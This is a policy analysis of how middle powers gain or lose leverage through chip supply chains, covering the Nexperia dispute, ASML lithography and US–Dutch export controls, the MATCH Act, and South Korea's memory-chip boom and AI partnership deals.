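Nexperia makes simple chips that often cost only a few cents but go into almost every car. It is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its output to China for packaging. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power to block Nexperia's decisions, because it feared Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng.

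On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The Dutch government controlled the head office, but it had no authority over the Chinese packaging plant and could not quickly replace it. Trump and Xi's talks led to the agreement to restart shipments, and the White House listed it among China's commitments. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

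The Netherlands met none of the three conditions comfortably. It kept some legal power because the court's measures stayed in force after the government suspended its own. But Nexperia's European management had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant. The plant then looked for Chinese suppliers to replace them, and the European side had also begun to replace the plant.

A year later, the two halves were fighting in court. In November 2026, Nexperia claimed $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for building a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech denies the allegations, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The Amsterdam court then barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China,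 according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are looking for investors to buy a stake in Nexperia. The officials deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed it.

### How buyers wear leverage away

A buyer that fears a cut-off can find other suppliers, make the product itself or redesign its own products to need less of it. In the invented example, the buyer would lose 50 in a cut-off. If a second supplier reduces that loss to 25, the buyer will no longer accept a concession that means losing 30, even if it is certain that the first supplier would carry out the threat.

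South Korea did this after 2019. It raised its yearly budget for materials and components from 827 billion won to 2.1 trillion won, or about $2.3 billion, as Haggard and Kim report. Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* gives Japan's share of South Korean imports before and after:

| Chemical | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% |
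| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% |

The Korean company Soulbrain finished a hydrogen fluoride plant early in 2020, only months after the controls began. Photoresist took until the end of 2022, when a Korean company started mass production. The trade economist Jeong In-gyo said South Korea had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials it could have bought for 100. That premium is modest for a chipmaker, because a stopped production line would cost it far more.

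Rare earths take longer to replace. The IEA says new mines take about eight years on average. A second magnet plant planned by the US company MP Materials should open by 2028, according to Caixin Global (2025). China can also discourage competitors by selling cheaply again. S&P Global warns that easier trade with China could push down prices and undermine billions of dollars of investment in other countries. To protect MP Materials from this, the US Defense Department has guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material.

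Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held in June 2026, says leverage may be a "depreciating asset" that a country can use only once. The three cases partly support this. South Korea bought much less Japanese hydrogen fluoride after one round of controls, but China could still use the threat of rare-earth controls more than a year after it first imposed them. How fast leverage fades depends mainly on how long the buyer needs to build a replacement.

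A middle power that supplies reliably gives its customers less reason to look elsewhere, but customers who are sure it will always deliver have no reason to make concessions. Governments may also struggle to use bargaining power that belongs to a private company. guywj adds that forcing successful companies to serve foreign policy could discourage founders from setting up in the country.

### US pressure to move chip production

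The United States has been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips without waiting for an ally to threaten it. In August 2025, Trump announced a tariff of about 100% on imported chips, with an exemption for companies that build factories in the United States. In January 2026, he imposed a much narrower tariff of 25% on certain advanced processors. It exempted processors for US data centres, so American AI companies could avoid most of the cost.

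The threat of higher tariffs gave foreign chipmakers a reason to invest. Under a deal announced the same month, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. While a company is building a US chip plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the special chip tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the tariff-free limit falls to 1.5 times.

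South Korea pledged $350 billion in 2025, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. In return, Washington promised chip tariff terms at least as good as those for any country with a comparable chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan. Japan pledged $550 billion across a wide range of industries. Its first three projects, announced in February 2026, were a gas power plant, an oil export terminal and a factory for industrial diamonds. The size of these pledges is therefore a poor guide to how many chips the United States will be able to make.

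The promised US plants are opening slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, began volume production at its first Arizona plant in late 2024 and planned to start at the second in 2027. Samsung aimed to open a plant in Texas in 2026, and SK hynix planned to begin packaging memory in Indiana in 2028. On those schedules, most of the promised capacity would not yet be operating at the end of 2026. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, but Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that was impossible.

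Foreign plants may also make the supplier and the host country more dependent on each other. In 2025, TSMC still had to send advanced AI processors from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. A US plant that relies on Taiwanese engineers, research and packaging could not run normally for long if Taiwan cut it off, and TSMC would lose money on its investment. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours this kind of balanced interdependence, in which countries develop products together and none has much more leverage than the others.

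Building plants abroad risks giving the host country leverage over the owner. According to *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025* (Koh, 2026), Samsung and SK hynix make an estimated 30–40% of their memory chips in China. This exposes them to both Chinese policy and US export controls. A Taiwanese-owned plant in Arizona could likewise give the US government something to threaten.

Even if the dependence is balanced, the supplier has less leverage than before. Suppose, in the invented example, that the supplier builds a US plant that still needs parts and engineers from the supplier's country. The buyer would now lose 35 in a cut-off instead of 50, and the supplier would lose 25 instead of 10, because it could lose the plant. The buyer would still rather concede and lose 30 than be cut off, but the supplier would lose more in a cut-off than the 20 it hoped to gain from the concession. Both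 sides have good reason to keep trading, and the supplier has less chance of winning new concessions. Much of Taiwan's leverage depends on whether its newest production methods and the engineers who develop them stay in Taiwan.

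## Semiconductor equipment: what the Netherlands and Japan can bargain with

Taiwan's newest chip factories run on machines from the Netherlands and chemicals from Japan. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If any single product can give a middle power influence over Washington, it should be these machines. The United States tested that influence between 2022 and 2024, when it pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China.

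### How lithography prints a chip

A chip contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, under many layers of wiring. Lithography draws the pattern for each layer, much as a darkroom prints a photograph from a negative:

1. A coating machine spreads a thin film of photoresist over a silicon wafer and bakes it.
2. The lithography machine, or scanner, projects light onto the film using a mask that carries the pattern of one layer. It prints one small area at a time until it has covered the wafer.
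3. The light softens the photoresist where it lands (in some types it hardens it), and a liquid washes the soft parts away.
4. A corrosive chemical etches the uncovered areas, while the remaining photoresist protects the rest.
5. The factory strips off the photoresist, adds new material and starts on the next layer.

An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. Each pattern has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (billionths of a metre). Engineers call the alignment error "overlay", and governments use it to decide which machines to put under export controls.

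The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. A common estimate of the narrowest line a scanner can print is:

width = k × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process, and it cannot go below 0.25 if the scanner prints a layer in one pass. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres. With k at 0.3, the formula gives:

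| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Narrowest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV, low NA | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| EUV, high NA | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

A chipmaker can make finer patterns with a DUV machine by printing the same layer in several passes. ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that this costs more, takes longer and causes more defects. Chinese factories have to do it because they have been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019.

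### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, the machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, hitting each one twice. This heats the tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, which makes it give off EUV light. The German company Trumpf makes the laser, and Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source, which has more than 450,000 parts. Another German company, Zeiss, is the only maker of the mirrors.

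ASML owes its monopoly partly to American decisions, which Dylan recounts in the same study as the three conditions for leverage. In 1996, Congress cut funding for EUV research, and Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML and Zeiss started their own in 1998, and the two groups merged in 1999. ASML got a licence to make the machines, but Nikon and Canon did not because of US tensions with Japan. In 2001, ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading US lithography company, which left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the US patents.

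A newcomer trying to compete with ASML would now have to spend tens of billions of dollars on development. It would also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. ASML stations engineers beside its customers' machines who can learn some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, only by doing them.

### Japan's machines and materials

Japan makes no EUV scanners, but it supplies many of the other tools and materials chipmakers use. Tokyo Electron makes most of the world's machines for coating wafers with photoresist and developing them. It also sells tools for etching wafers and depositing thin layers of material on them. Gigaphoton makes lasers for DUV scanners, and Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion machines. According to ORF Middle East, three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, together dominate the supply of photoresist.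 South Korea continued to buy most of its imported photoresist from Japan even after Japan's 2019 export controls.

Cutting off photoresist would take effect faster than cutting off scanners. A factory that cannot buy new scanners can keep running its old ones and only loses the chance to expand, but one that cannot buy photoresist has to stop when its stock runs out, and the chemical keeps for only months. The nearest Dutch equivalent would be to withdraw ASML's service engineers and spare parts.

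The United States probably also has less legal control over a Japanese chemical than over a scanner with many American parts. Japan's weakness is that it depends on the United States for its defence and as an export market. It has used these materials as leverage against South Korea but never against the United States, so nobody knows how the US government would react.

ORF Middle East considers supporting materials the most realistic way into the chip supply chain for other middle powers. South Korea's slow progress with photoresist after 2019 suggests that even this route takes years.

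### The US–Dutch talks, 2022–2024

To find out whether ASML gave the Netherlands leverage, Dylan interviewed senior former officials of both governments who had taken part in the talks, and sorted their answers into categories. The published post, a preview of a longer paper, quotes the officials anonymously, and its text does not give the number interviewed.

The talks concerned immersion DUV machines. Controls came in several rounds:

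| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | Controls 11 types of US-made chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | Both | Make an unpublished deal to limit sales of immersion DUV machines to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the most precise machines (overlay of 1.5 nm or less) |
| October 2023 | US | Claims authority over less precise Dutch machines (up to 2.4 nm) if they are for advanced chips |
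| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for those machines, which replaces the US claim |
| December 2024 | US | Extends its controls to ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

Dylan concludes from the interviews that without US pressure, the Dutch would not have imposed their controls when they did. One former US official said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". ASML had a lot to lose, since China accounted for 70% of its sales of immersion machines in 2024.

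There are some signs of Dutch leverage. The US controls of October 2022 first hurt American toolmakers, especially Lam Research. Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls at the time, called the October measures a "down payment" to show allies that the United States was making sacrifices too. The measures also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. The Dutch then took five months to turn the January 2023 deal into controls, and issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Even the US claim of authority in October 2023 helped the Dutch, because they could tell Beijing that they had no choice.

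Dylan thinks these signs are weaker evidence than they seem. The United States would not have adopted the 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking. The US and Dutch governments had agreed on the timetable for the Dutch controls in advance. When US officials noticed how many machines were going to China, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, and the Dutch government revoked licences for two models.

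The most telling evidence comes from the reasons US officials gave for not using the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start. The rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software, and one former official called it a "pistol on the table". Some officials said that allies might redesign their products to avoid American parts, which would weaken future US controls, but the main reason officials gave was the value of alliances. No former US official mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation.

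The Netherlands easily meets the condition of having a product that is hard to replace, but it could not withstand escalation because ASML depends on the United States. ASML makes EUV machines under a US Energy Department licence, gets their light sources from California and has a large research site in Connecticut. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries to American customers, Washington could stop ASML from building the machines at all.

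The finding comes from one negotiation, in which the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from the United States or its suppliers. Having ASML was not enough to make Washington cautious in that case, but Washington might have taken an explicit threat more seriously. The officials were also recalling decisions from years earlier, and they may prefer to remember their restraint as loyalty to allies. Several said they should have moved faster, a view probably encouraged by the surge in sales to China.

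The Biden administration believed in alliances, and this protected the Dutch from harsher treatment whether or not they had leverage. That makes the result harder to apply to its successor. A government that cares less about allies has fewer reasons to hold back, though its allies also have less to lose by resisting.

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), three legal scholars, are more optimistic and argue that ASML's machines give Europe "great leverage". This is compatible with the interviews, since a government can have a powerful tool that nobody expects it to use. One interviewee said that using ASML as a weapon would mean taking risks that the Dutch had not been prepared to take.

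### The MATCH Act

The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reported in mid-2026 that US controls on chips and chipmaking tools had not changed substantively since December 2024. A US rule of 16 November 2026 concerns remote access to advanced chips, not the machines that make them. The main pressure on ASML now comes from Congress, where members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April. Its Senate sponsors want to stop China from buying "chokepoint" tools it cannot build itself, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

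As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers every immersion DUV machine, whatever its precision. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible 90-day extension. If they did not, US agencies would have to impose the controls. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China and would expire after five years. These terms may change, because the sponsor had offered a replacement text by the time the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

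The bill would also bar ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing machines in China's advanced factories, a ban that already applies to American toolmakers. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to fail within a year without servicing. But it argues that the factories would probably keep running, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and could work for other employers, and unauthorised suppliers already sell spare parts. Lithography parts would be the hardest to replace.

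Allied governments have responded by objecting and lobbying. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, quotes Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise" and EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, from Tech Policy Press, points out that the Dutch sent a trade delegation to Washington instead of applying pressure of their own.

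The bill was attached to the annual US defence bill in early December, but Senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). A delay would help the Dutch, though Gallego's remarks do not show that Dutch lobbying is the reason for it. He still expects enough support in Congress for further limits on China.

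Allies have successfully resisted such a rule before. In 1982, President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months, without those governments having to cut off any supplies to America. According to ChinaTalk, such defiance is less likely now. The pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, whereas chip tools mainly matter to a few companies, and the Netherlands and Japan already tolerate some US enforcement of this kind.

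### Whether ASML now limits the supply of AI chips

ASML (2026) told investors in July that it expected to ship about 65 low-NA EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines that year. It planned to raise its capacity for both by 30% in 2027, to about 85 EUV and 170 DUV machines, and was considering another 30% increase in 2028. Orders already covered nearly all the EUV machines planned for 2027.

Three months later, Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that ASML no longer expected its planned output to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, mainly because of AI investment. Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

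There does not appear to be a shortage of scanners in 2026. ASML said in July that it had managed to build the additional machines its customers asked for that year. A shortage is therefore a forecast for 2027 and 2028, and it depends on plans that customers can still change. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, adds that more scanners produce more chips only if the rest of the factory keeps up. Chipmakers can also upgrade the scanners they already have.

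A shortage of chipmaking machines would reduce the MATCH Act's effect on ASML, because ASML could sell waiting customers some of the machines that China could no longer buy. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML would still lose the service income from machines already in China, and Chinese buyers mostly want equipment for less advanced chips, which other customers may not need in the same quantities.

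### Chinese machines and other substitutes

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine. ORF Middle East, which relays the report, says the machine is not yet commercially viable. A prototype is still far from a product that prints thousands of wafers a week with few defects. ASML got its EUV licence in 1999, and chipmakers began mass production with its machines about twenty years later. China could be faster, because it knows that the method works and can study ASML's solutions.

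Estimates of China's progress vary partly because they cover different machines. At an event described in CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven*, several participants thought China's chipmaking equipment was closer to two years behind that of the United States than ten. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level advanced chips require, but that lithography is China's great weakness. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Caixin (2026) that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress. He has an interest in reassuring investors, but the technical difficulty of lithography supports his claim. This evidence suggests that Chinese competition threatens Tokyo Electron more than ASML over the next few years.

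Other methods, such as nanoimprint lithography, could in theory replace EUV. Nanoimprint presses the pattern into the wafer with a stamp, so it needs no EUV light. Canon has invested in it for years but has not solved the problem of stamps wearing out. Dylan cites analysts who do not expect it to replace EUV for the most advanced chips soon. If it did, the chokepoint would move from the Netherlands to Japan, another middle power, because the leading supplier would be Japanese.

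The Dutch government would lose bargaining power with Washington if China learned to make its own scanners. Washington wants Dutch help in keeping such machines from China, and that help would then be worth little. American companies would still need ASML as much as before, since they would be unlikely to buy Chinese scanners.

### Income and influence

ASML earned €5.0 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from €2.1 billion on €7.5 billion a year earlier. It expects sales of €44–45 billion for the whole year. Dylan thinks the company could charge much more for its machines.

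Only part of this stays in the Netherlands. ASML earned about €10.6 billion after tax in the first nine months of 2026. At its expected tax rate of about 17%, that implies a tax bill of about €2.2 billion, not all of it owed in the Netherlands. The country also gains from wages and from ASML's spending on suppliers, which came to €16 billion in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. But ASML had the leverage in negotiations over where it would expand, and the government has had to pay to keep it growing at home. ORF Middle East describes a €2.5 billion Dutch programme for infrastructure and education, meant to stop ASML from expanding abroad.

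The political returns are much smaller. At best, the Dutch won a few months of extra sales, some American restrictions on American companies and an excuse to give Beijing. This falls far short of guaranteed access to frontier models. In June 2026, Washington barred all foreigners, including Dutch citizens, from Claude Fable 5.

The Netherlands and Japan may do better by offering cooperation than by threatening to withhold machines. The House bill requires officials to report on incentives that could persuade allies to adopt the controls, and ChinaTalk notes that the Senate version emphasizes incentives more. The two governments could ask for access parity in return for stopping sales and servicing in China. But the House bill limits what they could get, because the United States would impose the controls without them after 150 days. After that, their consent would be valuable only for improving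 enforcement and sparing Washington a quarrel with its allies.

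## Memory chips: South Korea's position in the shortage

Memory chips are already in short supply, while the shortage of ASML's machines is forecast for 2027 and 2028. Two South Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make most of the world's memory chips. South Korea in 2026 is therefore a good case for examining whether scarcity can give a middle power influence as well as income.

### How stacked memory feeds an AI processor

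An AI processor holds little data itself and keeps the rest, including the model it is running, in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor must read much of the model from memory. As a result, the processor often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait for data by using many more data lines. An ordinary module of DDR5, the DRAM used in most new servers and PCs, has 64 data lines. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation on sale, has 2,048. At about 8 billion bits a second per line, a stack delivers roughly 2 terabytes a second, or 40 times as much as a fast DDR5 module.

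If a model has to read 200 gigabytes for each token, eight HBM4 stacks could supply enough data for 80 tokens a second, and eight DDR5 modules enough for about two. Real systems serve many users with each reading of the model, which raises the total number of tokens per second, but memory bandwidth still limits it.

Thousands of data lines fit only over a very short distance, so the manufacturer stacks DRAM chips on top of one another. It etches tiny vertical holes through the chips, fills the holes with copper and grinds the chips thinner than a human hair. It then bonds eight or twelve of them on top of a base chip that manages the data traffic. A packaging plant places the finished stacks beside the processor, on a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them.

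One bad layer can ruin a stack, so taller stacks fail more often. If each layer has a 97% chance of working after bonding, 78% of eight-layer stacks work but only 69% of twelve-layer stacks. Even SK hynix, the market leader, had trouble with the data signals in its HBM4. The research firm TrendForce said this delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter of 2026 (cited in 권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

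HBM also makes other memory scarcer. The American company Micron estimated in 2024 that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same amount of storage. Each wafer moved to HBM therefore removes more ordinary memory than it adds in HBM. SK hynix's managers similarly told investors that they doubted a glut was near. They said more factories do not automatically mean more supply, because advanced products use more resources and finer circuits no longer raise output as much as they used to.

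### Who makes it

The research firm Counterpoint estimates each company's share of revenue. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives its figures for HBM, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) those for all DRAM:

| Company | HBM, Q1 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix (South Korea) | 58% | 50% | 29% |
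| Samsung (South Korea) | 21% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron (US) | 21% | 18% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | – | – | 9% |

Samsung may since have taken the lead in HBM. The research firm Bernstein used regional export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. It makes little difference to South Korea which company is ahead, because together they had over four-fifths of the HBM market in the second quarter.

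Ordinary memory brings in most of the two companies' DRAM revenue. They sold about $128 billion of DRAM of all kinds in the third quarter, according to TrendForce figures reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). If Bernstein is right, HBM made up only about an eighth of that. AI agents are one reason for the demand for ordinary DRAM, because they rely more on general-purpose processors, which use it. Counterpoint says that AI data centres now install one such processor for every two AI processors, compared with one for every four before. South Korea's position is weaker than its HBM share suggests, because Chinese and Taiwanese companies also make ordinary DRAM.

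### Prices, profits and contracts

Counterpoint reports that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, although the volume shipped grew by only about 4%. Over the same period, revenue from flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, rose by around 400% on 14% more volume (Choi, 2026, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*). That makes the average price of flash memory about 4.4 times what it was a year before.

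Most of this increase became profit. SK hynix (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion) and operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, a margin of 80%. Net profit, after tax and financial items, was 39.8 trillion won. A year earlier, in what was then a record quarter, the operating margin was 47%, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

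Prices are still rising, but more slowly. The contract price of a common DDR5 chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November, while the price of flash memory fell from $30.60 to $28.20 in November, according to *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026). TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by less because long-term contracts now cap the price of about half of all purchases, and PC and phone makers cannot afford to pay much more. It forecasts that the average HBM price will rise by 121% in 2027, partly because buyers are switching to the more expensive HBM4.

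SK hynix said on an October investor call that it has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, usually for five years (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and each sets a price range and requires safeguards such as a deposit. Counting sales still under negotiation, the company considers its DRAM and HBM sold out through 2029. It says customers want more than twice what it can supply, and it expects the shortage to last until 2030.

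Buyers have competed for memory chips in unusual ways. The Korea Daily's *Memory Semiconductor Shortage* (2026) retells a Wall Street Journal story in which Elon Musk offered Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, a long-term contract and then financial guarantees for a new plant. Both times, Lee asked what else Musk could offer. The story comes from an investor who had spoken to Musk. Some technology companies have also housed staff next to Samsung's plants to track deliveries daily.

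Some large customers, reportedly including Nvidia, plan to use less memory in each AI processor by using eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones. With 24 memory chips, a manufacturer can build three eight-layer stacks instead of two twelve-layer ones, so the same supply goes into more processors. SK hynix says this will not hurt its business, because buyers are stretching a limited supply and each chip in the next generation will hold more. The plans show that buyers can redesign their products when memory is scarce, even if they cannot do without it.

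### Exports, growth and tax

South Korea's exports reached a record $121.6 billion in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Chips accounted for $63.0 billion, or 52%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Between February and November, the Bank of Korea raised its forecast for economic growth in 2027 from 1.8% to 4.1%, after expected growth of 3.9% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's central bank raises 2027 growth forecast to 4.1 pct* (2026). The bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, acknowledged that the boom had not yet fully reached household spending, according to Lee's *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (2026).

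The boom has also brought in a lot of tax. Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026) gives the finance ministry's forecast of 478.6 trillion won in tax revenue for 2026, up from 373.9 trillion in 2025. The ministry expected the combined operating profit of Samsung and SK hynix to rise from 91 trillion to 638 trillion won. Corporate tax lags behind profits because companies pay part of it the following year. The ministry forecast 136.4 trillion won of corporate tax for 2026, and Park's *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (2026) gives the ministry's forecast for 2027 as 216.7 trillion.

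Corporate tax would be about 132 trillion won higher in 2027 than in 2025, which is about a quarter of the increase in the two companies' profits between 2025 and 2026. This is only a rough estimate of the state's share of the extra profits, since other companies also pay corporate tax and the years do not match exactly. Still, South Korea has largely escaped the problem that Leicht describes, in which a country imports AI services and has less to tax, because American spending on AI now funds part of its budget.

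### The San Francisco agreements of July 2026

President Lee Jae Myung met the heads of Nvidia, Broadcom, OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco on 24 July 2026. In a speech his government called the San Francisco Declaration on AI (separate from the November declaration of the same name), he said South Korea wanted to become "an irreplaceable pillar of the global AI supply chain". This goal resembles Japan's strategy of indispensability, but Lee presented South Korea as a reliable supplier and did not threaten to withhold anything.

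The science ministry counted six agreements, which 서 (2026), in *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력*, lists:

| Korean side | Partner | Subject | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | Broadcom | Memory and chip manufacturing through 2030 | $200 billion |
| SK hynix, SK Telecom | Nvidia | Memory sales and a data centre of up to 2 gigawatts | Over $500 billion |
| SK hynix | Microsoft | Long-term memory sales | Not given |
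| SK Telecom | Anthropic | Investment in a gigawatt-scale data centre | Not given |
| Samsung SDS | Anthropic | Selling Claude to businesses and training engineers | Not given |
| Naver | Nvidia and Brookfield | AI data centres around the world | $10 billion |

The government put the chip partnerships at $950 billion. Yi (2026), in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*, splits this into $200 billion for Samsung and $750 billion for SK Group. Up to $250 billion of SK's share is outside the Nvidia deal, and the published list does not break that amount down by customer. The total also covers more than memory, because the Nvidia figure includes data centres.

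Much of the total does not appear to be binding. Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum of understanding, and SK and Nvidia signed a letter of intent, according to *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026). Companies normally use such documents to record plans before they negotiate a contract. *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership* (Shilov, 2026) found "little to no details" in the Nvidia announcement. The smallest deal may have the firmest terms, since Naver announced a $1 billion investment from Nvidia and an infrastructure supply contract worth up to $9 billion with Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm.

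OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with Samsung and SK are a reason for caution. The preliminary agreements mentioned 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes as a production target and not a binding order.

Even if every July plan becomes a contract, the plans may bring only modest new business. SK's $750 billion over five years averages $150 billion a year, about half of SK hynix's current annualized sales. Customers are asking for twice as many chips as the company can make, so it could probably have sold most of these anyway. The agreements make its future sales more certain, which is valuable in an unstable industry, but $950 billion is a poor measure of what South Korea gained.

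The data centres could be a more important gain. SK Telecom plans to build a 2-gigawatt data centre, which would use about as much power as two large nuclear reactors produce. Nvidia agreed to give SK priority for Vera Rubin, its newest AI system. Other buyers compete for these processors, so this is the clearest case of a Korean company using its memory supply to get something it might not have been able to buy with money alone. The government spoke of 5 gigawatts of data centres in total, but in June SK had already announced plans for 5 gigawatts by 2029, so the government's figure may include little new capacity.

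None of the six agreements, as the ministry describes them, guarantees South Korea access to frontier models. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, will help Korean businesses use Claude and train engineers to support it. Anthropic could not continue this sales partnership if the US government again ordered the company to cut off foreigners, as it had six weeks before the meeting. Access parity would need a promise from the US government, which was not a party to any of the agreements.

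### Lobbying by customers and governments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to South Korea at the end of October. He met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with Chey Tae-won, SK Group's chairman. OpenAI needs memory for its data centres and for the AI processors it is developing with Broadcom, and Samsung had just said that its HBM for 2027 was sold out. The Samsung talks were about using AI in Samsung's business. Jie sees the trip as a sign of the chipmakers' growing bargaining power, but reports no new promise about models.

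Chey had warned in July that the shortage could become an issue between governments. According to Moon (2026), in *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*, he said foreign governments had begun to lobby for their own industries and predicted, "Governments will start pressuring other governments soon". He called current prices abnormal and said that if they stay this high, they will raise the cost of phones and PCs, attract new competitors and invite the kind of retaliation that other Asian exporters have faced.

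Chey was also arguing for more factories, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but Japan's experience supports him. Japanese companies dominated DRAM in the mid-1980s, and the United States pressed Japan into an agreement on chip trade. In 1987, it accused Japan of breaking the agreement and imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics. Although Washington was complaining that Japanese chips were too cheap rather than too expensive, market dominance still made Japan a target. Samsung was among the companies that gained from Japan's decline.

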